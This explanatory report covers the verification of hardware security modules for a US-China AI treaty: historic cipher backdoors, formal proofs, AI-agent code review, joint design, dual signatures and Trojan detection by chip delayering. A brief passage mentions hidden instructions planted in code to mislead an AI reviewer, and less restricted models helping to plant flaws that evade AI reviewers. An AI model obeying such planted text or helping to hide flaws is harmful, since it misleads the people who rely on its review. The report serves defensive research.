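Reviewers can work out what a circuit does, but they may not be able to tell why its designers chose a particular number or table. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA) of planting weaknesses. Both specifications were public, but some of the reasons behind them were not. The facts that later came out about the two standards were very different.

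IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government published it in 1977. DES contains eight substitution tables that scramble small groups of bits. The designers kept their rules for choosing the tables secret, so critics feared a hidden shortcut for breaking the cipher. Around 1990, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small changes in a cipher's input affect its output. DES resisted it much better than it would have with random tables. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the designers had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept this secret to avoid revealing the technique.

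Anyone could see the serious weakness in DES, which was that its keys have only 56 bits, allowing about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a government could afford a machine to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built one that found a key in under three days. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted 48-bit keys.

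Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. In simplified form, it takes a secret number *s* and calculates an output *r* and the next secret:

$$r = x(sQ), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = x(sP)$$

Here *x* means the first coordinate of a point. The standard listed *P* and *Q* without explaining where *Q* came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger. Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The generator discards only 16 bits of each output, so this person could try the 65,536 possibilities, recover the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

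$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

This reveals the next secret and therefore every later output. Calculating *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is infeasible, so nobody else could use the backdoor or prove that anyone knew *d*.

Outsiders found the danger about a year after publication, but NIST did not withdraw its approval of the generator until 2014, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness. The network company Juniper used the generator in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced this one constant, which could have allowed the intruder to decrypt customers' traffic.

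Publication let outsiders correctly suspect a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG and wrongly suspect one in the DES tables, but for years they could not confirm or rule out either. A rival government that reviews a root of trust should therefore ask why each constant and table was chosen and where it came from. Asking would have immediately shown that the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG lacked an adequate explanation. It might not have settled the suspicion about DES, because the real reason for the choice of tables was secret.

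### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can establish some facts about a design without any judgement of the designer's motives. An engineer writes a property, which is a precise statement that the circuit must always satisfy. A program called a model checker then works out whether any sequence of inputs could violate it. A property could state, for example, that debugging is off whenever the chip is in production:

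$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{state} = \text{production} \;\rightarrow\; \text{debug} = \text{off}\big)$$

**G** means "at every clock cycle". The model checker either proves the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends with debugging on in a production chip. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) explains that a successful proof rules out a whole class of violations in the modelled design, under the stated assumptions. Because the proof covers every 64-bit value, including the one dangerous value, making the trigger rare doesn't help a saboteur.

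Researchers have applied these methods to OpenTitan and its relatives. In 2023 one team added an access-control mechanism to Earl Grey, put deliberately malicious circuits beside it, and used a formal method to guarantee that the circuits could not bypass the mechanism and tamper with protected parts of the chip. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) covers a variant of OpenTitan's processor core, so its result does not automatically apply to the core in the shipping chip.

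A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write. After the first HackTheSilicon contest, in 2018, the organisers tried leading commercial formal tools on 31 flaws in the contest design. Although they already knew where each flaw was, they could write suitable properties for only 17 and detected 15. A property can also pass without testing anything, which *LASA* (2025) discusses as vacuity. For example, the debugging property above would pass if a modelling error meant that the chip could never reach its production state.

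OpenTitan gives reviewers an unusually good starting point. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) found that 31 of its circuit blocks have a machine-readable configuration file, and that 28 of those files list the block's security countermeasures, 283 in all. Three other open hardware sources in the comparison have no such record. A rival's engineers could turn OpenTitan's list into properties to check, but they would have to add their own, because someone who had planted a flaw would be unlikely to list the safeguard it breaks.

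The RTL also describes the chip only in ones and zeros, so it omits how much power each operation draws and what signals the chip radiates. A chip can therefore leak a key through its power use even if a proof shows that the key never reaches an output pin. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect a chip's logic to be much easier to verify than its physical defences.

The proof does not automatically extend to later forms of the design, such as the netlist. A corrupted RTL-to-netlist translator could add a Trojan to a design that reviewers had proved correct. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the software equivalent, a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it translates, including new copies of itself. A separate program called an equivalence checker can compare the netlist with the RTL. If each state used its own checker, a saboteur would have to corrupt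 the translator and both checkers to avoid detection. Each state would need its own model checker for the same reason. Only an examination of the finished chip can reveal changes made in the factory.

Large designs are also hard to verify formally, because each added memory bit doubles the number of possible states. Engineers therefore usually prove properties of single blocks and make assumptions about the rest. When the 2018 organisers tried to model their whole chip, the tool ran out of memory and crashed. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* describes formal methods as indispensable for specific security questions but rarely sufficient for a full system.

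### Review and proof by AI

AI has already made review much cheaper. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents to review root-of-trust code. One agent first summarises the project's security rules, and others each examine a single file. A sceptical reviewer agent then rejects weak findings, and another agent tries to reproduce the rest by running a test against the unmodified code.

Maintainers confirmed 64 of the system's findings in Caliptra, OpenTitan and the related firmware project OpenPRoT as previously unknown security flaws. The number of distinct flaws is smaller because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and the researchers did not remove duplicates. The definition of a security flaw includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with another ability, such as physical access.

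Five of the confirmed flaws were in OpenTitan's RTL, and the project's extensive tests had not caught them. The system found all five in a single $146 scan of 23,500 lines from the top level of Earl Grey, with no false alarms. Any government could afford a hundred such scans, which would cost under $15,000 in total.

Repeating scans is worthwhile because a single scan misses many issues. Five scans of Caliptra firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. Of the 34 known Caliptra flaws, the system found 10 with this model and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. It had initially spotted 18 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its review stages wrongly dismissed eight. All these flaws appear to be honest mistakes, so the system could find a smaller share of flaws planted deliberately.

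Rival states would also have to change how the system works. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the AI model's supplier is trustworthy and that the code contains no hidden instructions meant to mislead the reviewer, but a government could not assume either. It could remove the comments from the code before the scan and run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The system supports local models, though the published results come from commercial ones.

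Even a perfect reviewer would struggle to judge an open block if the design around it is private. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used an automated AI workflow to test one block of an open Nvidia AI accelerator. The block passed on 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the rest of the chip, which might stop unauthorised requests before they reach the block. A reviewer of Caliptra would face the same difficulty.

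Proof has traditionally taken far more work than review. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years in the 2000s. AI now helps with several parts of this work. *LASA* uses language models to write security properties, and *NeuroAbs* (2026) uses AI to simplify a circuit so that the model checker has less to search. *NeuroAbs* tests its method mainly on open processor cores, because many other open designs lack a good specification and few come with formal properties.

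The older judgement that full verification takes too much work is therefore becoming less valid, at least for the digital logic of a small module. Deciding what to prove will remain hard even when the proofs take little work. Paria and colleagues checked every property that their AI model wrote, because such properties can refer to the wrong signal or describe a reset incorrectly. It would be sensible for two rivals to write separate lists of properties and require the design to satisfy both. If one side deliberately left out a safeguard, the other side's list could still include it.

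### What attackers gain

Publishing a design saves attackers the work of reverse-engineering the finished chip, which a thief or a small criminal group might never manage.

Secrecy would do much less to stop the prover, which can pay for years of such work. If one of the two states designed the module, it already has the design files, and keeping them secret would handicap only the other state. Publication is therefore less of a disadvantage for a treaty than for an ordinary product.

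Cheap AI review makes timing more important because an attacker can run the same scan for $146 and keep the results private. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details of their new findings partly because flaws in ROM and RTL may persist in chips already in use. A prover that found such a flaw first could use it to forge reports without disclosing it.

AI can also help plant flaws. Commercial models often refused when MacDonald and colleagues asked them to write new vulnerabilities, but the researchers expect less restricted or specially trained local models to comply. Paria and colleagues mention the CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenge, whose participants must use AI to insert Trojans or other weaknesses into open designs and then exploit them. A saboteur could also use the rewording tool that Rostami and colleagues built, which disguises the code around a flaw while automatic checks confirm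 that the circuit still behaves the same way.

A state could test each version of its planted flaw against every available AI reviewer, then submit one that none of them detects. The defender has the advantage of time, because the flaw must also escape every better model that later examines the public files. Late discovery would expose the cheating but would not repair modules already in service, so the two states would want a long review period before they send the design to a foundry.

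The two governments could also show the design only to each other. In 2003 Microsoft began letting governments, including those of Russia and China, inspect the source code of Windows. A similar private exchange would give both states' experts access without helping criminals. But it would also exclude the university researchers and contest teams who have found flaws in OpenTitan, and other countries would have to trust what the two governments said about the result.

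## Designing a security module jointly with a rival

Reviewers of a finished design often have to guess why its designers made their choices. If engineers from both states work on the design from the start, each side can demand a reason for a choice before it becomes final. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would make subtle backdoors much harder to hide, and that joint design may be most needed for physical tamper protection.

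### The case for a new design

A treaty module needs features that commercial products lack, and it has to resist a stronger attacker. Manufacturers also tend to build security functions so deeply into their own processors that a government could not easily require other companies to copy just those functions. Open projects avoid much of this problem, and Aarne and Petrie note that governments or philanthropists could easily increase their funding. But someone else has already made the design choices in an existing open project.

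In a joint project, engineers have to defend each choice to people who are looking for a hidden motive. Suppose one side's engineers propose that the module accept debugging commands for one second after it powers on. The other side's engineers ask what this achieves that a test before delivery would not. If there is no good answer, the two sides drop the feature. In an existing design, other circuits may already depend on such a feature, and the designer can reply that removing it would cost too much.

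This method exposes design choices made without a good reason. A careful saboteur would instead pick, from several defensible options, the one its own laboratories know how to defeat, and give a sound engineering reason for it. Joint design reduces the opportunities for this but does not eliminate them.

Aarne and Petrie would not use such a slow process for every component. They think reviewers can check software, firmware and the guarantee processor's logic after someone else has written them. Formal proofs can cover every possible input to that logic. Nobody can list every possible physical attack, though, so testers who fail to get through an enclosure with a particular drill or laser have not shown that every other tool would fail too.

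For example, many secure enclosures contain a mesh of fine wires that sets off an alarm if anything cuts it. If A chose gaps of 100 micrometres between the wires because its laboratory could drill a 50-micrometre hole through them, the number would still look reasonable to later reviewers. In a joint project, B's drilling experts could insist on smaller gaps without proving that A meant to cheat.

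Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc design the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want to make an enclosure that the other could not open. The designers would have few chances to use a backdoor if the chips' owner kept them away from the chips.

### From threat model to sign-off

Aarne and Petrie give the principle of joint design but no detailed procedure. A workable procedure could begin with a threat model, which lists the attackers the module must resist and what each can do. Side A would include an intelligence service that plants a leak, and Side B would include an owner that can destroy hundreds of modules while practising an attack. The simplest rule is to accept every threat that either side names. Neither side then has to reveal how it knows about an attack, but the module becomes more expensive.

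The engineers next write a specification, giving a reason for each requirement and recording the alternatives they rejected. They should also leave out any feature the treaty does not need. For example, OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip has a USB connection, which a module that only signs reports could omit.

The specification also needs constants, and here the two sides can avoid having to trust each other's explanations. A and B each pick a random number, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, and publish only its hash. Once both hashes are public, they reveal the numbers and compute a shared seed:

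$$c_A = H(r_A), \qquad c_B = H(r_B), \qquad \text{seed} = H(r_A \,\|\, r_B)$$

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match the hash it had published. A fixed public formula then turns the seed into the constants. If the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG had produced its point *Q* this way, nobody could have known the secret number that opened the backdoor. The side that reveals its number last could still back out if it disliked the result, but the other side would see this.

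A team from each state could independently write the RTL from the same specification. An equivalence checker or a large set of shared tests would then compare the two versions, and each difference would point to an error, an ambiguous requirement or sabotage. The states would manufacture one version and keep the other as a reference.

Separate teams make some of the same mistakes, however. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 versions of one program, written separately by students. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Two teams working from the same specification would also both build in any weakness it contains.

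Both sides then attack sample modules with full access to the design files. An existing pilot offers a model for these tests. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. In a treaty project, each state would need the same control over its own tests, because otherwise the other state could steer it away from a weak point.

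At sign-off, each government signs a hash of the complete set of files, including the written reasons. Changing even one character afterward would change the hash, so neither side could quietly send a different version to the foundry and claim the other had approved it.

### Which country's cryptography?

Choosing the algorithms would be one of the hardest parts of a joint US-Chinese design, because neither country's approved list includes the other's algorithms. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must generally use products validated against NIST's standards. Those standards include the signature scheme ECDSA, often used with the elliptic curve P-256, and the hash function SHA-256. China has its own standards, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption, and its regulators expect important domestic systems to use them.

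A treaty could exempt the module from both sets of rules, but each government would still have reasons to doubt the other's choices. The P-256 curve comes from a seed number of unexplained origin. The Chinese standard lists the numbers that define its recommended SM2 curve but gives no seed. Researchers have published no practical attack on either curve, but a suspicious state could point to Dual_EC_DRBG. The two states could generate a third curve with the shared-seed method, but that curve would not meet either country's existing rules.

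The TPM standard already accommodates countries that want to use different cryptographic algorithms. Version 1.2 relied on RSA and the hash function SHA-1, and China developed a competing standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module, around its own algorithms. TPM 2.0, which became an international standard in 2015, gives each algorithm an identification number and includes the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 alongside the American ones. A chip can have a separate bank of registers for each hash function. The profile for ordinary PCs makes the Chinese algorithms optional, so one standard can serve both markets even though many chips support only one country's algorithms.

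This compromise lets each customer choose, but under a treaty both governments have to rely on the same report. B worries that A will forge a report showing compliance, and A worries that B will forge one showing a violation. The safest course is to put both signatures on every report. The module would measure each piece of startup code with both hash functions and keep two register values. It would then sign the inspector's random number and both register values, together called *M*, in two ways:

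$$\sigma_1 = \text{ECDSA}\big(\text{SHA-256}(M)\big), \qquad \sigma_2 = \text{SM2}\big(\text{SM3}(M)\big)$$

The inspector accepts the report only if both signatures are valid. Each signature needs its own hash function and its own key. If both used SHA-256, someone who could find two messages with the same SHA-256 hash could defeat both signatures at once. An ordinary TPM report carries one signature, so an inspector using TPM 2.0 would have to ask for two reports.

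The second signature adds only 64 bytes, compared with 4,627 bytes for an ML-DSA-87 signature. It protects against a weakness in one country's algorithm, but someone with a large quantum computer could forge both. The module would also need post-quantum signatures, so the same dispute could arise over those. In February 2025, a Chinese standards institute began asking for proposals for new algorithms, including post-quantum ones.

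Both signatures would also fail if someone had tampered with the noise source. ECDSA uses a new random number *k* for each signature. Anyone who can predict *k* can take a signature (*r*, *s*) on a message with hash *z* and calculate the private key *d*:

$$d = \frac{sk - z}{r} \pmod{n}$$

Here *n* is a public constant of the curve. SM2 has a similar weakness. To guard against this, each state could contribute its own noise circuit, and the module could hash the two outputs together. The result would be unpredictable if at least one circuit produced random noise and neither could adjust its output to the other's.

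A is also concerned that a dishonest module can hide a message in *k*, where anyone who knows the signing key can read it. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, discovered such hidden channels in 1978. He was studying an American scheme that would have let the Soviet Union count missiles without learning which silos held them.

Each elliptic-curve signature can hide about 32 bytes. If 10,000 modules each sent one report a minute with two signatures, they could leak about 340 gigabytes a year, enough to hold a large AI model. At one report a day, the total falls to about 230 megabytes. A could insist on infrequent reports, or on a protocol in which its own equipment contributes to each random number. With either precaution, using both countries' signatures is a reasonable and cheap solution.

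### What governments have built together

Nuclear arms control provides the closest precedents. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured one nuclear explosion at each other's test site to see whether they could verify a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Under the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how inspectors could check plutonium from weapons without learning secret details of its shape or composition.

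The UK and Norway began a similar project in 2007. They built an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and displays only a yes-or-no answer.

| Project | Who designed the equipment | Electronics | What it demonstrated | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Each country brought its own | The American system sent electrical pulses down a buried cable and timed the echoes as the shock wave crushed it | Each side could estimate the size of an explosion at the other's test site | A protocol in force from 1990 allowed on-site measurements of this kind |
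| AVNG, a measuring system from the Trilateral Initiative | A Russian weapons institute at Sarov built it, with American laboratories helping on requirements and funding | Neutron and gamma-ray detectors, with processing behind an information barrier | In 2009 it showed Russian and American specialists whether plutonium samples met agreed limits | Never used to verify weapons material |
| UK–Norway information barrier | Specialists from both countries, together | A gamma-ray detector and purpose-built boards with simple processors | A working prototype that checked for weapons-grade plutonium | Research and exercises only |

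Amodo, which has a commercial interest because it builds verification equipment, cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for AI verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also credits the experiment with helping progress on arms control. The experiment is weaker evidence for a shared module, because the two countries mainly compared results from equipment that each had designed itself.

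The AVNG is closer to a joint design with a rival, since specialists from two rival states agreed on what it should measure and how it should hide the details. It was demonstrated 13 years after the Initiative began and seven years after it ended. The British and Norwegian designers shared the work most fully, but their countries are NATO allies and had little reason to sabotage each other.

The electronics in all three projects were also much simpler than a root of trust. A specialist can trace the connections on a purpose-built board with a few small processors, while OpenTitan has hundreds of thousands of lines of source code and transistors too small to see under an ordinary microscope. The projects show that rivals can agree on a measurement and on how much it should reveal, but none of them produced a jointly designed security chip that was then used under a treaty.

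### Technology transfer, attack knowledge and delay

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research rival states could share. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They thought two areas, verification mechanisms and shared protocols, might be particularly suitable. But they warned that a participant could put a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure, which is the main danger in designing a root of trust with a rival.

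Sharing the logic of a security module would give a rival little new technology, because anyone can download OpenTitan and Chinese companies already make TPMs. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Tamper-responsive enclosures are harder to share, because similar methods protect military electronics.

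Export controls also restrict work on enclosures more than logic design. Bucknall and colleagues explain that researchers who work with colleagues in a rival country may have to check those colleagues against sanctions lists and consult a US control list that includes encryption software. US rules generally exempt material that is freely available to the public, including most published encryption source code, so an open project could do much of its logic design without a licence. This exemption would not cover private advice, unpublished test results or laboratory equipment, all of which are needed for work on enclosures. The two governments would probably have to write an exemption for enclosure work into their agreement.

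The hardest objection to answer is that a state may not want to reveal the attacks it knows. Suppose A's experts know a laser technique that defeats the proposed sensor, and A also uses it to open B's military devices. If they report it, B will fix those devices too. If they don't, the module stays vulnerable, and A may later use the technique on the modules in its own data centres. Requiring each side to explain its design choices makes this worse, because a state's best reason for a choice may be secret, as it was for the substitution tables in DES.

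A rule that accepts every threat without explanation helps, because A can ask for a stronger sensor without mentioning the laser. But it works only if A wants the module to be strong. A state that plans to cheat will stay silent, so each side has to rely on its own attackers to find weaknesses the other is hiding. Outside laboratories could also help, since they have no weapons to protect and can build a reputation by publishing what they find.

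A joint design would also take years. OpenTitan took about eight years to reach Chromebooks, even though its partners wanted the same result. International projects can be even slower. Bucknall and colleagues note that the fusion reactor ITER, which several rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule. AI tools can now write and check hardware code much faster, but they cannot speed up negotiations between governments or the long testing that an enclosure needs.

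Aarne and Petrie expect the parties to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, which would be better than nothing, and to develop the permanent one afterwards. This is a sensible way to deal with the delay. The parties could use an existing open root of trust in the first modules and spend the longer joint effort on the enclosure. They would also need to plan from the start to replace those modules, or the interim design could easily become permanent.

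### The 2026 talks and unofficial research

The United States and China have opened official talks on AI, but there is no public record of a channel for designing verification hardware. The dialogue they started in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi discussed shared safety standards in Beijing. They reached no agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

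In September the two governments held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. These describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention verification research.

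In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). After the leaders met again that month, he said they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Officials could add verification devices to the exchange on testing, but neither government has announced this.

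They would also have to decide who should take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, argues that neither government has an institution that combines technical knowledge of advanced AI with the authority to make commitments. It says the Geneva talks ended partly because generalist diplomats and security officials had run them. A joint module would need still more specialists. They would include each country's cryptographic authorities and people who break into chips for its intelligence services, and those agencies have the most to lose from sharing what they know.

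Relations could also worsen before any such work begins. The day after the November summit, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought new US restrictions on AI chips, among other things, could strain the truce between the two countries.

Researchers outside government have gone further than the officials. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and American researchers. They examine how to turn AI governance goals into specific claims that an outsider can check. They discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on the mechanisms. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both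 countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

The paper shows that researchers from the two countries can work together on verification in public, but it does not commit either government to anything. It is also not fully independent support for the conclusions of Bucknall and colleagues, because Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann co-wrote both works.

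Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties work together, from coordination, in which they pursue agreed goals separately. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which is closer to coordination. Two national teams could start that way, each publishing a threat model and attacking the same open design. They would need no shared laboratory and little secret information, and would produce much of the material a joint project would need. The enclosure would still have to wait until the two governments allowed their specialists to meet.

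## Checking that a fabricated chip matches its published design

After two governments approve a set of design files, they still have to check conformity, meaning that the fabricated chip matches its published design. Baker and colleagues split this check into two comparisons, one between the finished chip and the layout, and one between the layout and the circuit it should implement, which traces back to the RTL. A module has to pass both because a factory could accurately print a sabotaged layout or print something other than a clean one.

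Engineers can compare the layout with the RTL entirely on computers. Comparing the chip with the layout requires a laboratory, and the most informative methods destroy the chip.

### Comparing the layout with the RTL

The obvious check is to rerun the design software on the published RTL and compare the layouts, but the software may not produce the same layout twice. Nobody can compute the best arrangement of a million cells and the wires between them, so the programs search for a good one, often on many processors at once. If one processor finishes slightly earlier on the second run, the search can take a different path and end in a different layout that works equally well. Baker and colleagues note that the programs may trade repeatability for efficiency. They also warn that rerunning them can take a lot of computing power, quoting Amazon's figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for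 a single modern design, though a small security module would need far fewer. Even a matching layout would not rule out sabotage by the software itself, because a corrupted program can produce the same corrupted layout twice.

Circuit extraction works in the opposite direction, from the drawing back to the circuit:

1. Software finds each transistor in the layout by its characteristic overlap of shapes.
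2. It follows the metal wires, and the vertical connections between layers (called vias), to see which transistors connect.
3. It groups the transistors into logic gates, which gives a netlist.
4. An equivalence checker compares that netlist with the RTL.

The check compares gates and their connections but ignores where each gate sits, so two different layouts of the same circuit both pass, while an extra gate or connection shows up as a mismatch. Chip companies already run a similar check on their own layouts to catch mistakes before manufacture. Baker and colleagues say the layout must also contain no analogue additions, which a list of digital gates could leave out.

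Checking a chip against its published design requires the layout and the foundry's cell library, which are usually confidential. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a post by a blockchain research company, suggests that the foundry could show them to a few chosen reviewers. Each reviewer would publicly confirm that the layout follows from the netlist and that images of a real chip match the layout. One honest reviewer would be enough to expose a false claim, so a treaty might need only two, one from each state. Flashbots also considers cryptographic proofs of the match that wouldn't reveal the files, but expects them to need a lot of computation.

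Some foundries have published the rules for old processes, such as SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, and using one of these would remove the need for secrecy. Flashbots estimates that the same chip differs 20-fold in cost and five- to tenfold in power or speed between 130 and 28 nanometres. Two governments could probably accept these drawbacks for a small module that does not have to process data quickly.

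The foundry's routine edits to the layout make it harder to compare the published layout with the chip. If the two states tolerated small differences, a saboteur could hide a malicious change among them. It would be safer to obtain the edited files that the mask shop uses and run circuit extraction on those as well.

### What a saboteur could change

A hardware Trojan might shut a chip down, leak a key or weaken its random numbers. Inspectors looking at the chip can see only the physical change that causes these effects, and the kind of change determines which layer they have to photograph.

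| Kind of change | What differs from the layout | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Added logic | Working gates in gaps that the layout fills with inactive "filler" cells | The transistor layer |
| Replaced logic | One gate in place of another of the same size | The transistor layer, in finer detail |
| Changed wiring | The connections between unaltered gates | The metal layers |
| Changed doping | The impurities that give transistors their electrical properties | The transistor layer, but only with a technique sensitive to doping |
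| Analogue change | A component that responds to voltage or charge instead of ones and zeros | The transistor or metal layers |

Researchers at TalTech, a university in Estonia, made a test chip, one millimetre square, that contains four Trojans. They used ordinary chip-design software, so a saboteur inside a foundry would already have the necessary tools.

### Taking a chip apart

Delayering means removing a chip's layers one by one and imaging each, which destroys the chip. To image the whole circuit, a laboratory usually starts at the top and works down through the metal wiring to the transistors. To check only the gates, it can start from the back, which is quicker because the transistors lie at the bottom of the stack.

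Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, took the quicker route in a study they published in 2023. Their procedure had five steps:

1. *Removal.* They milled into the chip from behind and dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, a chemical that exposed the back of the transistor layer.
2. *Imaging.* A scanning electron microscope swept a beam of electrons over the surface and took thousands of overlapping pictures.
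3. *Alignment.* Software stitched the pictures together and matched them to the layout. The stitched image came out slightly trapezoidal, so shifting and scaling it was not enough, and the researchers had to correct its perspective.
4. *Identification.* The software cut out a small image of every cell and labelled it with the type that the layout gave for that position.
5. *Comparison.* Filler cells have no vias, so a via in a filler position indicated added logic. For working cells, the software compared each image with a reference image of the same type of cell and flagged those that looked different.

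The reference images came from the chip under inspection, so the method needs a trustworthy layout but not a chip that inspectors already know to be good.

Photography takes most of the time. If a square chip has sides of length *L*, each picture covers a square of width *w*, and each picture takes time *t*, the total is roughly

$$T \approx \left(\frac{L}{w}\right)^2 t$$

The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for a 130-nanometre chip with sides of 1.5 millimetres. At the slowest setting, a detailed picture takes about eight minutes. Covering the chip with pictures 100 micrometres wide takes 225 pictures and about 30 hours. Pictures 20 micrometres wide show five times as much detail in each direction, but covering the chip takes 5,625 of them and almost 31 days. Using a quarter as many pixels in each direction cuts this to about two days. An inspector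 therefore has to decide before starting how small a change is worth looking for.

### Four chips compared with their layouts

Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctorate and sent them out for manufacture, so the team had both the layouts and the silicon. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so Moos changed the layouts instead, which created the same kind of mismatch as altering the chips would have, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Compared with its changed layout, each chip appeared to have four added cells and six replaced ones, in random positions. The rest of the team searched for them without knowing the positions.

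| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells compared | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

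Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The 517 false alarms were about 0.015% of the cells, few enough for a person to check every one. Dust and debris caused many of them, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better results with a clean room and a microscope built for chip imaging.

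Steffen Becker, who worked on the study, told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost several million dollars. He thinks the procedure is worthwhile only when the buyer already has a concrete suspicion. That makes sense for a company buying ordinary chips, but two rival governments would have that suspicion from the start. They would also have only one or a few module designs to check, and the microscope would be a minor expense in their budget.

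Detection was easier in the experiment than it would be in a real case of sabotage, because the cells were changed at random, whereas a saboteur would choose replacements that look like the originals. The inspectors also compared only the standard cells, using an image of the transistor layer, so they would have missed a Trojan made purely by rerouting wires. Finally, 28 nanometres is a coarse process compared with those used for current AI chips, which matters if the root of trust is a block on the AI chip's own die.

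The team published the pictures and altered layouts as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, withholding the positions of the changes so that others could test their own methods. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used this material to find out whether the misses came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. They located the vias in up to 50 examples of each cell type and averaged out the noise. Then they scored how closely two patterns of vias, *A* and *B*, agree:

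$$S = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the two patterns together have 16 vias and 12 of them coincide, the score is 0.75. The software flags a cell when another cell type fits its vias better than the type in the layout. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original study had missed, and cut the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres it raised more than 5,000 false alarms, because bright specks in the pictures looked like vias. The two methods fail in different circumstances, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using them together.

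The researchers also found pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns, so a sharper image of the same kind would not distinguish them. Three of the four cell libraries contained at least one such pair, and the 28-nanometre library had five. Most pairs consist of a gate and its logical opposite. To test the danger, the researchers altered the design files for two layouts of Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses, and found that swapping two or three cells was enough to disable its privilege checks. They did not manufacture the altered designs.

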